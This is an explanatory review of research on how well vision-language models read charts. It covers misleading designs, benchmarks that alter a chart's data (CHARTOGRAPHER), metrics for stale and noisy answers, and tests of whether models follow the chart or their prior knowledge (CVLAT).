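Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on map colours. Some of these maps use shades so similar that a reader may be unable to tell the values apart, so the design can remove evidence much as a stain would. The answer key is still based on the data.

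### Describing the chart before answering

Mahbub and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors without retraining the models. They had the model first write a structured description of the chart, including its data values, the range and direction of its axes, and whether it is drawn in 3D. The model then answers the question with both the image and this description in its prompt. The instructions do not say that the chart may be misleading, but the description template partly hints at this with an optional field for visual warnings.

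The average Deception Score fell for eight of the ten models and rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-2B. GPT-4o's average fell from 0.50 to 0.26 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.10 to 0.02, but GPT-4o's score for inverted axes was still 1.35. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the description lowered the score for inverted axes from 2.11 to 0.95 but raised the score for truncated axes from 0.15 to 0.30. Because the score is the difference between two errors, it can also fall when a model gets worse at reading the faithful charts.

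The researchers compared the two Gemini models on 50 misleading charts to see why the method helped one and not the other. Sometimes Gemini 2.5 Flash copied a wrong value into its description and then reasoned from it. In other cases the description was right but made no difference. For one chart, Flash recorded that the axis was inverted but still answered as if the line were falling.

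## Do answers change when the data change?

A model that ignores its charts passes every invariance test. Detecting it requires an equivariance test, in which the experimenter changes the data so that the correct answer also changes.

In an early version of this test, Wang and colleagues replaced the whole chart for 174 questions from older benchmarks. The new charts came from scientific preprints, were about as complex as the originals and suited the same types of question. The proprietary models scored about as well as before, while most of the open-weight models lost accuracy. But the new charts differed in subject, layout and style as well as data, and any of these differences could have caused the loss.

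Jiang and colleagues built CHARTOGRAPHER, released in May 2026, to change the data and leave the rest of the chart alone.

### Turning a picture into a program

A published chart is only an image, so nobody can alter its data without first recovering them. CHARTOGRAPHER works in five steps:

1. GPT-5.2 examines the chart and writes out its data, together with a Python function that draws the chart from those data. The function fixes the style and layout, so running it on other numbers gives a chart of the same design.
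2. Automated checks compare the redrawn chart with the original. If they find a mismatch that needs correcting, GPT-5.2 revises its work, up to five times.
3. Human reviewers deal with problems that revision can't fix, such as overlapping labels or unreadable values, and reject charts that remain too far from the original.
4. GPT-5.2 writes a second function that fills the same table with new values. Running it with ten random seeds gives ten altered datasets per chart. The instructions ask for new rankings, proportions or trends, and not only small random shifts.
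5. A third function computes the correct answer from whatever data the table holds. The question normally stays the same word for word, with minimal edits if the new data would make it unanswerable.

The researchers started with 335 charts from ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum and kept 321. Most of the rejected charts had unusual designs, such as energy-flow diagrams with many crossing paths. The remaining charts came with 440 questions, 150 from ChartQA, 148 from CharXiv and 142 from ChartMuseum. Each question has a family of twelve images: the original chart, a redrawing with the original data, and ten variants with altered data.

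Nine proprietary and six open-weight models answered every question in every family. Each model received only the image and the question, and wrote a brief rationale before its answer. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the answer matched the correct one. It required exact matches for names and labelled years, but accepted errors in values read from an axis if they were too small to see at the image's resolution.

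The redrawing is an important control because earlier experiments showed that a new drawing style alone can change a model's answers. The researchers audited the redrawings of all 98 retained ChartMuseum charts. Every redrawing differed slightly in style from the original, and none had a major flaw. They judged 138 of the 142 questions to be about as hard as before, two easier and two harder. However, they did not rate the difficulty of the variants in this audit, and new data can make a question harder even when the design is the same.

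### Why average accuracy can hide the failures

Three of the measures are plain averages. Original accuracy (OA), reconstruction accuracy (RA) and variant accuracy (VA) are the shares of correct answers on the original charts, the redrawings and the altered charts. Relative variant change (RVC) expresses the difference between the first and the last as a percentage:

RVC = 100 × (VA − OA) / OA.

Conditional variant accuracy (CVA) is the share of correct answers on altered charts, counting only families where the model answered correctly on the original chart. This excludes charts that the model couldn't read in the first place.

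Suppose there are 100 charts, each with one altered version. A model solves 60 of the originals. After the change, it solves 42 of those 60 and 18 of the 40 it had failed.

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

After the change, the model fails on 18 of the 60 charts it had solved, so its CVA is 42/60 = 0.70. It also solves 18 charts it had failed before, so accuracy stays at 0.60 and RVC is zero despite the new failures.

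Something close to this happened on CharXiv, where RVC averaged +1.1% across the 15 models while CVA averaged 0.625. Redrawing the charts explains part of the discrepancy. The models answered 49.6% of the questions correctly with the original images and 54.0% with the redrawings, possibly because the redrawings are sharper. That gain offset a loss from the new data. RVC was −6.1% when measured from the redrawings.

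An average of percentage changes can also mislead by itself. If one model rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and another falls from 0.80 to 0.70, their average RVC is about +19%, even though their average accuracy falls. CVA avoids this problem because it doesn't divide a change by a small starting score.

GPT-5.4's results on ChartMuseum show how the measures are related. It solved 100 of the 142 originals (OA = 0.704), and its VA was 0.554. It answered 634 of the 1,000 variants of the solved originals correctly, so its CVA was 0.634. It also got about 36% of the variants of the other 42 originals right, so the new data evidently made some of those questions easier.

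### Results by benchmark and model

These are the CVA scores of ten of the models, with the averages for each full group:

| Model | ChartQA | CharXiv | ChartMuseum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.952 | 0.848 | 0.634 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.942 | 0.791 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.931 | 0.801 | 0.630 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.915 | 0.698 | 0.584 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.544 | 0.447 |
| **Average of nine proprietary models** | **0.929** | **0.726** | **0.579** |
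| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.920 | 0.641 | 0.533 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.887 | 0.548 | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.844 | 0.508 | 0.372 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.893 | 0.428 | 0.355 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.726 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| **Average of six open-weight models** | **0.851** | **0.473** | **0.410** |

Most models that answered correctly on an original ChartQA chart also did so on the altered versions, but even the best model failed on more than a third of the variants of ChartMuseum charts it had answered correctly. This difference fits Tang and colleagues' earlier finding that the words and numerals printed on a chart are enough to answer most ChartQA questions but few ChartMuseum ones.

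The proprietary models did better on average, but this is weak evidence about open-weight models in general, because all six open-weight models tested were small. The largest, Pixtral-12B, has 12 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks and about the same as GPT-4.1, which scored 0.911, 0.646 and 0.533.

Each model's CVA also covers a different set of charts. GPT-5.4's covers 100 ChartMuseum families, while GPT-4o's covers 49, which are presumably easier on the whole. This should favour GPT-4o, the weaker model, so the difference between their scores probably understates the real gap.

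The failures tended to cluster in particular families. GPT-5.4 got all ten variants right in 19 of the 100 ChartMuseum families whose originals it had solved. If its errors had been spread at random across the 1,000 variants, its 63.4% accuracy would have produced only about one such family (0.634¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). So GPT-5.4 handles some charts correctly however their data change, but fails repeatedly on others.

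### How much of the loss comes from the data?

A CVA below 1 seems to show that a model failed to follow the new data, since it had already answered the question correctly once. That inference requires the model to answer correctly again when nothing in the data has changed. The redrawings make it possible to check. Pooling all 15 models gives the following:

| | ChartQA | CharXiv | ChartMuseum |
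|---|---|---|---|
| Originals solved | 1,985 | 1,102 | 959 |
| Redrawings of those also solved | 1,894 (95%) | 910 (83%) | 744 (78%) |
| Loss with the same data | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| Loss with altered data (1 − average CVA) | 10% | 38% | 49% |

On every benchmark, the loss with unaltered data is a little under half the loss with altered data. The comparison is approximate because the pooled counts give more weight to models that solved more charts, while the average CVA weights all models equally. Even so, the natural baseline for CVA on ChartMuseum is about 0.78 rather than 1, so a score of 0.51 is a shortfall of about 27 points rather than 49.

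Redrawing the charts did not make the ChartMuseum questions harder overall. Compared with the originals, 215 of the models' answers changed from right to wrong and 213 from wrong to right. Some of this apparent instability may come from the small differences in style, and some from randomness in the models' output, since Jiang and colleagues left the hosted OpenAI and Gemini models on their default settings.

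A model whose answers are unstable will fail on some variants of the questions it first answered correctly, even if changing the data has no effect on its ability. If a model guesses among four options, it will be right on a quarter of the originals. CVA counts only those cases, and the model will again be right on a quarter of their variants, so its CVA will be 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues tried conditioning on a correct answer to the redrawn chart instead of the original. CVA on ChartMuseum rose only from 0.512 to 0.528, so the gap remains, as they conclude. But this control still selects charts based on a single correct answer, which might be lucky. A stricter control would keep only the 744 cases in which a model answered both the original and the redrawing correctly, and then measure its accuracy on their variants.

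New data can also change how hard a question is. A variant may bring two bars closer together or put a peak between two labels. The original charts that a model solves tend to be the easier ones, and random new data will make some of them harder. So a model could lose accuracy even if it read every chart and had memorized none of them.

This cannot fully explain the ChartMuseum results if the variants are as hard on average as the originals, because easier and harder arrangements should then balance out across all the families. Yet average accuracy was 44.9% on the redrawings and only 36.2% on the variants. Either the generated data are harder to read or the models had some advantage on the original data, such as having seen them in training. Rating the variants' difficulty would help decide between these explanations.

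On simple charts, two models almost always updated their answers correctly when the data changed. Niu and colleagues also changed the heights of bars in their synthetic charts, moving the bar that each question was about by one step on the axis. This always changed the correct answer, so a model that repeated its earlier answers would have scored zero. Of the questions each model had answered correctly before the change, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.7% correctly afterwards and InternVL3.5-8B answered 98.1%. When a different bar was moved, which did not change the correct answer, both models kept more than 99.6% of their correct answers.

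The models had more trouble when the scale of the axis changed, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B keeping 73.8% of its correct answers and InternVL3.5-8B keeping 87.3%. Random instability can't account for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 26% loss, because the model hardly ever changed its answers when another bar moved. It could follow a change in height alone but seems to have had particular difficulty with some combinations of height and scale. Its CVA of 0.372 on ChartMuseum therefore doesn't reflect a general inability to respond to data.

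### Repeat runs and other judges

To measure the randomness directly, Jiang and colleagues repeated the ChartMuseum test twice on five GPT models. They counted a failure for each family in which a model solved the original but got at least one variant wrong. Of the 321 failures in the first run, 216 (67.3%) recurred in both later runs. The recurrence rate was highest for GPT-5.4 (62 of 81) and lowest for GPT-4o (25 of 47).

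A failure counted as recurring if, in all three runs, the model solved the original and missed at least one of the ten variants, which could be a different one each time. The condition on the variants is easy to meet, since a model that misread each one with an independent probability of 10% would make at least one error in 65% of runs. Requiring three correct answers on the original is stricter. The 67.3% therefore doesn't measure the share of individual wrong answers that were repeated, and it isn't a clean estimate of how often the model fails to update.

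The averages were steadier. Over the three runs, GPT-5.4 scored 69.0% on the originals and 55.8% on the variants, close to its first results. All five models did worse on the variants in every run, so the overall drop is not an accident of one run, though many individual failures may be.

The choice of judge made almost no difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini marked all 25,560 ChartMuseum answers again, and any two of the three judges agreed at least 98% of the time. The average CVA was between 0.511 and 0.513 with each judge. The judges could still make the same mistakes, and Jiang and colleagues note that it would be desirable for people to check the marks.

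Image resolution may also affect the results, because many of the originals are coarse images from the web. The researchers also tested redrawings reduced to 75% and 50% of their width and height. Differences in sharpness could affect the comparison between originals and redrawings, but they are a poor explanation for the loss from redrawings to variants, because the same function draws both.

### What would a reader score by never updating?

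The memorising reader from the three-bar example always answers "Birch", so it is right on every variant where Birch still has the highest value. If that is true of a share s of the variants, the reader's CVA is s, even though it never reads the new charts.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately include variants whose correct answer stays the same, reasoning that the visual evidence has still changed. They do not report separate results for these variants or say what share of the total they make up. CVA therefore combines, in unknown proportions, a test of whether answers change correctly with the data (equivariance) and a test of whether they stay the same when they should (invariance).

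The share of answers that stay correct when the data change probably differs between types of question. An answer such as 47 seats will seldom still be correct, but the name of the longest bar often will be if there are only a few bars. ChartMuseum requires at least four possible answers, so if new data made each of four equally likely to be correct, the memorising reader would score 0.25. On that benchmark, InternVL3-8B scored 0.355 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 0.348, not far above this hypothetical baseline.

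The effect on the published averages could be large or nothing at all. Let a be a model's accuracy on the variants whose answer stays the same. Its accuracy on those whose answer changes is then

(CVA − s × a) / (1 − s).

The open-weight models average 0.410 on ChartMuseum. Assuming s is 0.25, if they were right on every variant whose correct answer stayed the same, their accuracy on the variants whose answer changed was only 0.21. If they did equally well on both kinds, it was 0.41. For the proprietary models, which average 0.579, the corresponding figures are 0.44 and 0.58. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of variant would remove the uncertainty and require no new experiments.

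Models sometimes change a correct answer even when it remains correct. In one CharXiv chart, each line has a matching marker, and the question asked which line's marker was furthest from one of the axes. The correct answer was the same for the original chart and one of its variants. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all answered correctly on the original but switched to the same wrong line on the variant.

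### Stale predictions and noisy updates

The table divides the models' answers on variants of charts they had solved into correct answers, noisy updates (new wrong answers) and stale predictions (old answers repeated wrongly). The figures are percentages, averaged over the models in each group:

| Benchmark and group | Correct | Noisy | Stale | Share of errors that are stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
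| ChartQA, proprietary | 92.9 | 6.6 | 0.5 | 7 |
| ChartQA, open-weight | 85.1 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 16 |
| CharXiv, proprietary | 72.6 | 21.4 | 6.0 | 22 |
| CharXiv, open-weight | 47.3 | 37.8 | 14.9 | 28 |
| ChartMuseum, proprietary | 57.9 | 32.7 | 9.4 | 22 |
| ChartMuseum, open-weight | 41.0 | 43.2 | 15.8 | 27 |

In every row, noisy updates, in which the model gives a new but wrong answer, were more common than errors in which it repeated its original answer. On other tasks, repetition can account for nearly all the errors. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), images were edited to change a familiar count, such as the number of an animal's legs. Qwen-3B repeated its original answer in 131 of the 138 cases it had first got right.

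Some stale predictions will occur by chance. If a question has four possible answers and the correct one has changed, the old answer is one of three wrong ones, so a model that picked a wrong answer at random would repeat it a third of the time. The 22% to 28% stale rate on the harder benchmarks is no higher than that. On questions with many possible answers, chance would produce far fewer repeats, so the same rate would be stronger evidence that models tend to repeat old answers. Reporting the stale rate separately for each number of possible answers would show whether models repeat themselves more often than they would by chance.

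The scoring may also miss some repeated answers. Jiang and colleagues decide whether an answer has changed by comparing the text after tidying its format, while the judge accepts different wordings of a correct answer. A model that repeats a wrong answer in different words could therefore be counted as making a noisy update.

The rate of repeated answers varies between models in ways that overall accuracy doesn't predict. GPT-4.1 repeated its old answer on 12.8% of the ChartMuseum variants and GPT-4.1 mini on 6.1%, although the smaller model had the higher CVA. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had the highest rate, at 27.0%.

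A noisy update can be only slightly wrong. One ChartMuseum question asks in which month metal prices peaked. The answer is May 2024 in the original chart and December 2024 in one variant. The variant's axis doesn't label December, so a reader has to work out the month from the labels on either side. GPT-5.4 did this correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right part of the line but answered November, the nearest printed label. Both followed the change in the data but made a small reading error, on a question that the new data had made harder.

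Other updates are much further off. Three models were asked how many steps separate two points on a staircase-shaped line, and all correctly answered 4 on the original chart. On a variant where the answer was 6, GPT-5.4 answered 10, GPT-5.4 mini answered 5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated its 4. The noisy category includes both 5 and 10, so it doesn't measure how well a model tracked the change. For numerical answers, the size and direction of the change would be more informative.

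Jiang and colleagues examined 29 CharXiv families with many failures. Noisy updates were the main error in 26 families and stale predictions in the other three. Twelve families required following or comparing lines, often in one panel among several, and six required reading values or counting those beyond a threshold. The researchers chose these families for their clear failures, so the counts don't show how common each kind of error is overall.

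### Printed numbers and visual judgments

The ChartMuseum questions come with labels that help explain where updating fails. Tang and colleagues sorted them into four types, according to whether a reader would rely on the printed text, on the visual marks, on either, or on both together. These are the average CVA scores for each type:

| | Printed text | Either | Both together | Visual marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
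| Proprietary | 0.787 | 0.620 | 0.532 | 0.460 |
| Open-weight | 0.482 | 0.464 | 0.413 | 0.331 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gap between text and visual questions, scoring 0.952 on text and 0.468 on visual. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.930 and 0.524. One text question asked for a calculation using the seat numbers printed beside the names of political parties. When the data changed, the correct answer went from 47 to 72, and all the models whose answers are shown updated theirs to match. They only had to read the new numbers and repeat the calculation.

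The shares of variants whose answer stays the same probably don't explain this pattern. For charts without printed values, Tang and colleagues asked only for comparisons, and the answer is often the name of a line or bar. A name is more likely than a number to remain correct by luck when the data change. If this has any effect, it should raise the scores on visual questions, but those scores are the lowest.

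Instability could explain more of it. A correct answer to a difficult visual question is more likely to be a lucky one, and that luck won't carry over to the variants. To show how much this matters, the counts for charts redrawn with the same data would need to be split by question type.

The text scores are also the least precise. In ChartMuseum's test set, 123 of 1,000 questions are of this type. At that rate, about 17 of the 142 families would be too, and each model's CVA includes only the ones it solved. Ten variants of one chart share a design and a question, so they provide less evidence than ten separate charts.

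### Do the explanations point to memory?

A model may give a stale prediction because it has memorized the original chart. To look for signs of this, Jiang and colleagues compared each model's rationales for the original chart and the variant. They used all the stale predictions of three models on ChartMuseum and an equal number of each model's noisy updates, 504 comparisons in total.

They measured overlap in wording with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. GPT-4.1 mini also scored, from 0 to 100, how much the second rationale reused the first one's factual claims about the chart. It was not given the answers separately or the kind of error it was judging.

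| | Wording overlap, stale | Wording overlap, noisy | Claim reuse, stale | Claim reuse, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.512 | 0.407 | 89.1 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.465 | 0.400 | 86.8 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.454 | 0.389 | 85.6 | 65.7 |

The explanations for stale predictions were more alike on both measures, but this is expected because they support the same answer. Two rationales that conclude "Birch is the largest" will both describe Birch as large, whereas a rationale for a noisy update has to describe some other bar as large. A fairer comparison would use variants where the model correctly repeated its answer. If claim reuse were equally high there, the high scores in the table would not be unique to stale predictions.

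One case shows how hard the rationales are to interpret. The chart displays activities as irregular bands along an axis of ages, and the question is which of the "Time Wasters" lasts longest. The correct answer on the original chart is watching television. On a variant with a different correct answer, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all still answered watching television, and GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same rationale as before.

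The other two explanations changed in their details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the start of the television band at age 1 or 2 on the original and at 3 or 4 on the variant. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved it from about 6 to about 4. These models may have read the new chart but misjudged the bands, which have no clear end markers and had changed little in overall shape. If they had only recalled the original, the ages would probably have stayed the same. However, a written explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

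Jiang and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with memorisation, but say that their analysis can't distinguish memorisation from randomness, harder variants, misreading or faulty reasoning.

Unexplained accuracy may be a better sign than a repeated answer that a model saw a benchmark in training. In tests of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, *ChartAgent* reports correct answers that followed wrong intermediate steps, and values given to the decimal on charts that a person could hardly have read so exactly. The paper suggests that two public benchmarks may have leaked into the models' training data. A test could combine both signs by checking whether models are suspiciously precise on the original data and lose that precision on the variants.

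### Newer models

OpenAI has since released stronger models than any tested in CHARTOGRAPHER. On *Chartography* (2026), an unrelated benchmark of professional charts, GPT-5.4 scored 29.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.0%, both at high reasoning settings. GPT-5.6 Sol also switched to the new correct answer for 80% of the altered legends in LegendBench. CHARTOGRAPHER's scores therefore probably understate how well the best current models handle altered data.

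Jiang and colleagues also used OpenAI's default settings and asked for only a brief rationale. Mercor reports that GPT-5.4 scores 93.4% on the original CharXiv benchmark at its highest reasoning setting, so some of its errors might disappear with more reasoning. But more reasoning may not fix all of them. *Chartography* reviewed the models' reasoning and found that longer attempts often kept an early misreading and reworked its consequences without checking the chart again.

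## When a chart contradicts what the model knows, which does it follow?

If a model gives the same answer after a chart is altered, that is weak evidence that it answered from memory, because nobody knows what it had memorized about the original. The evidence is better when the chart contradicts a fact the model almost certainly learned in training. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* gives the example of a bubble chart of the planets with the sizes of Mars and Jupiter swapped. When asked "Which planet has the larger diameter?", a VLM that follows the chart answers Mars, while one that relies on its prior knowledge answers Jupiter.

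An answer can match the chart or not, and it can match the facts or not, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | Matches the facts | Contradicts the facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches the chart** | "Jupiter" on an accurate chart | "Mars" on the swapped chart |
| **Contradicts the chart** | "Jupiter" on the swapped chart | "Mars" on an accurate chart |

On an accurate chart, a model can answer "Jupiter" from the chart or from prior knowledge, and an answer of "Mars" doesn't show which source led to the error. On the swapped chart, "Mars" is good evidence that the model used the chart, since little else would suggest that answer. If it answers "Jupiter", it may have read the bubbles correctly but favored prior knowledge, or it may have failed to read them and used prior knowledge instead. An ordinary answer key counts both as errors, although only the second is a failure to read the chart.

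### Two tests of GPT-4

In early 2024, two groups tested GPT-4 on versions of VLAT, the visualization literacy test, and disagreed about how much it relied on prior knowledge. Bendeck and Stasko (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the GPT-4 Multimodal Language Model on Visualization Literacy*, gave it the original test and then 53 questions they had written, of the same types, about 12 new charts with artificial data. If GPT-4 had been recalling real data, its score should have dropped, but it did about as well as before and struggled with the same kinds of question. They found little evidence that prior knowledge had helped it. Their prompt told GPT-4 to answer only from the chart, but adding this instruction had made no major difference.

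Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, kept VLAT's topics but drew the charts with random values, making sure that no correct answer matched the original one. This test later became known as reVLAT. GPT-4 and an early Gemini model answered each of the 53 questions 120 times, with the options in varying order. GPT-4 beat chance on only 25 questions and Gemini on 24. The researchers also asked the questions without the charts and compared the results for 49 combinations of chart type and task. The chart significantly helped GPT-4 in 18 combinations and Gemini in 20. The researchers concluded that both models relied heavily on prior knowledge.

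As with *CrossPanel*, though, a small gain from seeing the chart may only mean that a model reads it badly. Some individual questions give clearer evidence. One map showed Indiana's unemployment rate as between 1.1% and 2.3%. When Hong and colleagues asked for the rate without offering any options, the two models gave a figure in that range once in 480 attempts, half of which included the map. Their other answers were close to the real rate. By contrast, when asked about a histogram of taxi ratings, for which they had no real-world answer to recall, the models named a rating in the correct range in 239 of the 240 attempts that included the chart.

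But low scores on random data can have other causes. When the taxi question came with answer options, GPT-4 got it right only 6% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, even though it had no prior knowledge of those taxis. It might have memorised the original test's answer, or the answer options might have caused the errors.

Hong and colleagues also replaced the proper names in the charts with labels such as "Party A". GPT-4's accuracy rose from 31% to 42% overall, and from 4% to 37% on a chart of political parties' approval ratings. The party names had evidently led it to wrong answers. But guessing would have scored 33% on those questions, so the 37% doesn't show that GPT-4 could read the chart.

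### Why random data cannot settle it

Random values test a model's reliance on prior knowledge only if they contradict that knowledge. One reVLAT chart plots the heights and weights of 85 men. A model has no prior knowledge of these men's measurements, so it can only read the chart or guess. The two groups may disagree partly because each used its own artificial data, and some charts would have conflicted with GPT-4's knowledge more than others.

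Even when a chart conflicts with the facts, the score treats misreading the chart and deliberately answering from the facts as the same error. Random data can therefore make a model look worse at reading charts than it is, while accurate data can make it look better.

Seto and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with new charts, new random values and Hong's original prompt. Gemini 3 Flash answered 93.7% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9%. GPT-5.2 Pro always answered VLAT's three pie chart questions correctly, whereas GPT-4 had always got them wrong in Hong's experiment. A model that usually relied on prior knowledge over the chart would be unlikely to do so well, although some of the charts may not have contradicted that knowledge.

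Claude's score is probably too low. The model tended to discuss every option before choosing one, and the grading program looked for a single letter, so it could mark a correct answer as wrong.

A few scores were still low. When asked for the extreme value on a stacked area chart, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro were never right, and Gemini 3 Flash was right 35% of the time. People had answered the equivalent VLAT question correctly 97% of the time. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the models misread the areas or relied on prior knowledge instead of the chart.

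### A test built from conflicts

The Counterfactual Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (CVLAT), from the same paper as the Mars example, is designed to separate the two. It replaces VLAT's data with false data on subjects a model should know about, such as economic indicators, political demographics and natural phenomena. It omits VLAT's questions about clusters and outliers, which depend little on facts, leaving 48 questions.

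Each question includes the answer that the chart supports, the answer that is true in reality, and an "Omit" option for a model that is unsure. Questions with four or five options also have distractors, which match neither the chart nor the facts. A model's choice can depend on the order of the options, so the researchers asked each question 120 times and varied that order. The 15 models gave 5,760 answers each.

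Two controls help explain those answers. The first replaces the names in the false chart with neutral placeholders, so that the model has no facts to recall. This estimates how well it can read the chart. The second removes the chart and instructs the model to answer the question from its knowledge, which estimates how often it can recall the fact. If a model reads the anonymous version of the Mars chart correctly but answers "Jupiter" when the names are restored, the names must have changed its answer.

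Removing names can also make a question easier to guess, as *See or Recall* found for maps and bubble charts, so the first control may overstate how well a model reads the chart.

### Scoring one question

The scoring starts with a correction for guessing. For each question, let S be the share of a model's answers that choose the option of interest, W the share that choose distractors, and D the number of distractors. The corrected score is

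max(0, S − W / D).

A model that guesses evenly among the options chooses the option of interest as often as each distractor, so it scores zero.

The researchers calculate four of these scores for each question. V is the score for the chart's answer on the ordinary CVLAT question, and F is the score for the factual answer on the same question. V_anon is the score for the chart's answer with the names hidden, and F_Q is the score for the factual answer without a chart. They then divide each CVLAT score by the matching control:

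- Visualization Fidelity: VF = V / V_anon
- Factual Alignment: FA = F / F_Q
- Visual-Factual Reliance Index: VFRI = (VF − FA) / (VF + FA)

A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. A model's overall VFRI is the average over the 48 questions. It runs from −1, for a model that always follows the facts, to +1, for one that always follows the chart.

One chart shows the quarterly revenue of technology companies, and the question compares IBM's second-quarter revenue with Facebook's. GPT-5.5 gave the chart's answer every time with the names hidden and 97% of the time with the names shown, so V_anon is 1 and V is 0.97. Suppose that the other 3% of its answers were the factual one, and that it always knew the fact when asked without the chart. Then F is 0.03 and F_Q is 1, which gives

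VFRI = (0.97 − 0.03) / (0.97 + 0.03) = 0.94.

If F_Q were only 0.5, FA would double to 0.06 and VFRI would fall to 0.88, because the same few factual answers count for more when the model knows the fact less often.

Dividing by the controls keeps a model that reads charts badly from appearing to prefer facts, but it makes the scores unstable when a control is near zero. A model that scores 0.02 on the anonymous chart and 0.10 on the named one gets a VF of 5 for that question. xAI's Grok 4.3 has an average VF of 1.07, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.99, although Grok gave the chart's answer only 17% of the time. VFRI limits this instability because each question counts for at most 1 in either direction.

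### Which models followed the chart?

The table gives the percentage of CVLAT answers that matched the chart or the facts, alongside the results of the two controls. The other CVLAT answers were distractors or "Omit".

| Model | Reads the chart with names hidden | Knows the fact without a chart | Follows the chart | Follows the facts | VFRI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 88.9 | 90.8 | 6.1 | +0.892 (0.77 to 0.98) |
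| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 83.2 | 79.4 | 13.7 | +0.669 (0.44 to 0.87) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.4 | 80.9 | 50.1 | 36.7 | +0.325 (0.04 to 0.59) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.1 | 84.8 | 63.5 | 30.8 | +0.310 (0.05 to 0.56) |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 84.7 | 49.0 | 38.3 | +0.247 (−0.01 to 0.50) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.5 | 77.5 | 56.3 | 31.4 | +0.208 (−0.07 to 0.47) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 73.8 | 46.0 | 38.2 | +0.172 (−0.11 to 0.45) |
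| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0 | 74.7 | 49.2 | 43.4 | +0.120 (−0.15 to 0.39) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.2 | 62.7 | 32.6 | 47.2 | +0.048 (−0.27 to 0.36) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 84.8 | 33.3 | 54.2 | −0.106 (−0.37 to 0.15) |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.7 | 63.7 | 17.2 | 59.8 | −0.293 (−0.48 to −0.10) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60.7 | 76.7 | 25.3 | 55.1 | −0.339 (−0.52 to −0.15) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 59.6 | 62.9 | 27.6 | 53.9 | −0.358 (−0.61 to −0.10) |
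| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.1 | 62.8 | 38.1 | 50.7 | −0.496 (−0.72 to −0.25) |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.8 | 57.6 | 17.5 | 57.8 | −0.594 (−0.78 to −0.37) |

The researchers describe nine of the 15 models as oriented towards the chart and six towards facts. But the intervals for six of the 15 include zero, so those models could lean either way. Of the other nine, four clearly favoured the chart and five the facts.

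The order of averaging can also affect which group a model falls into. Claude Haiku 4.5's average FA (0.671) is higher than its average VF (0.552), which suggests that it leans towards facts. Its VFRI is still positive because the researchers calculate the index for each question and then average the results.

Qwen3-VL-32B is the clearest case of a model that can read a chart and still answer from memory. It gave the chart's answer 73% of the time with the names hidden but only 38% with the names shown. The chart's values were the same in both cases, so an inability to read them can't explain the drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only 3 percentage points when the names were shown, although it had the facts in memory more often than any other model. Having a fact in memory therefore doesn't always lead a model to override the chart.

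The results for the two Grok models are harder to interpret. The models chose the factual answer more than half the time, but they read only about a third of the anonymous charts correctly. They may have relied on prior knowledge because they couldn't read the charts well.

The three Qwen models knew the facts almost equally often (about 63%), but the two larger ones favoured the facts over the chart much more than the smallest did. The researchers interpret this as a difference in how the models resolve conflicts. Size is a poor general explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured the chart more strongly than the smaller Flash-Lite did.

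### Accuracy on random data gives a different ranking

The researchers also gave all 15 models both VLAT, which has realistic data, and reVLAT, which has random data. If a large fall between the two meant that a model preferred facts to charts, the models with the largest falls should have the lowest VFRI. These six show that it doesn't work that way:

| Model | VLAT | reVLAT | Change in points | VFRI |
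|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 93.3% | −6.4 | +0.892 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.9% | 88.5% | −6.4 | +0.669 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 66.2% | −13.9 | +0.247 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 58.4% | 63.8% | +5.5 | +0.208 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.0% | 54.5% | −12.5 | −0.496 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.9% | 37.7% | −0.2 | −0.594 |

Grok 4.20's accuracy barely fell, even though it had the strongest preference for facts. Its accuracy was so low on both tests that it could not fall much. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B had similar drops in accuracy but opposite preferences on CVLAT.

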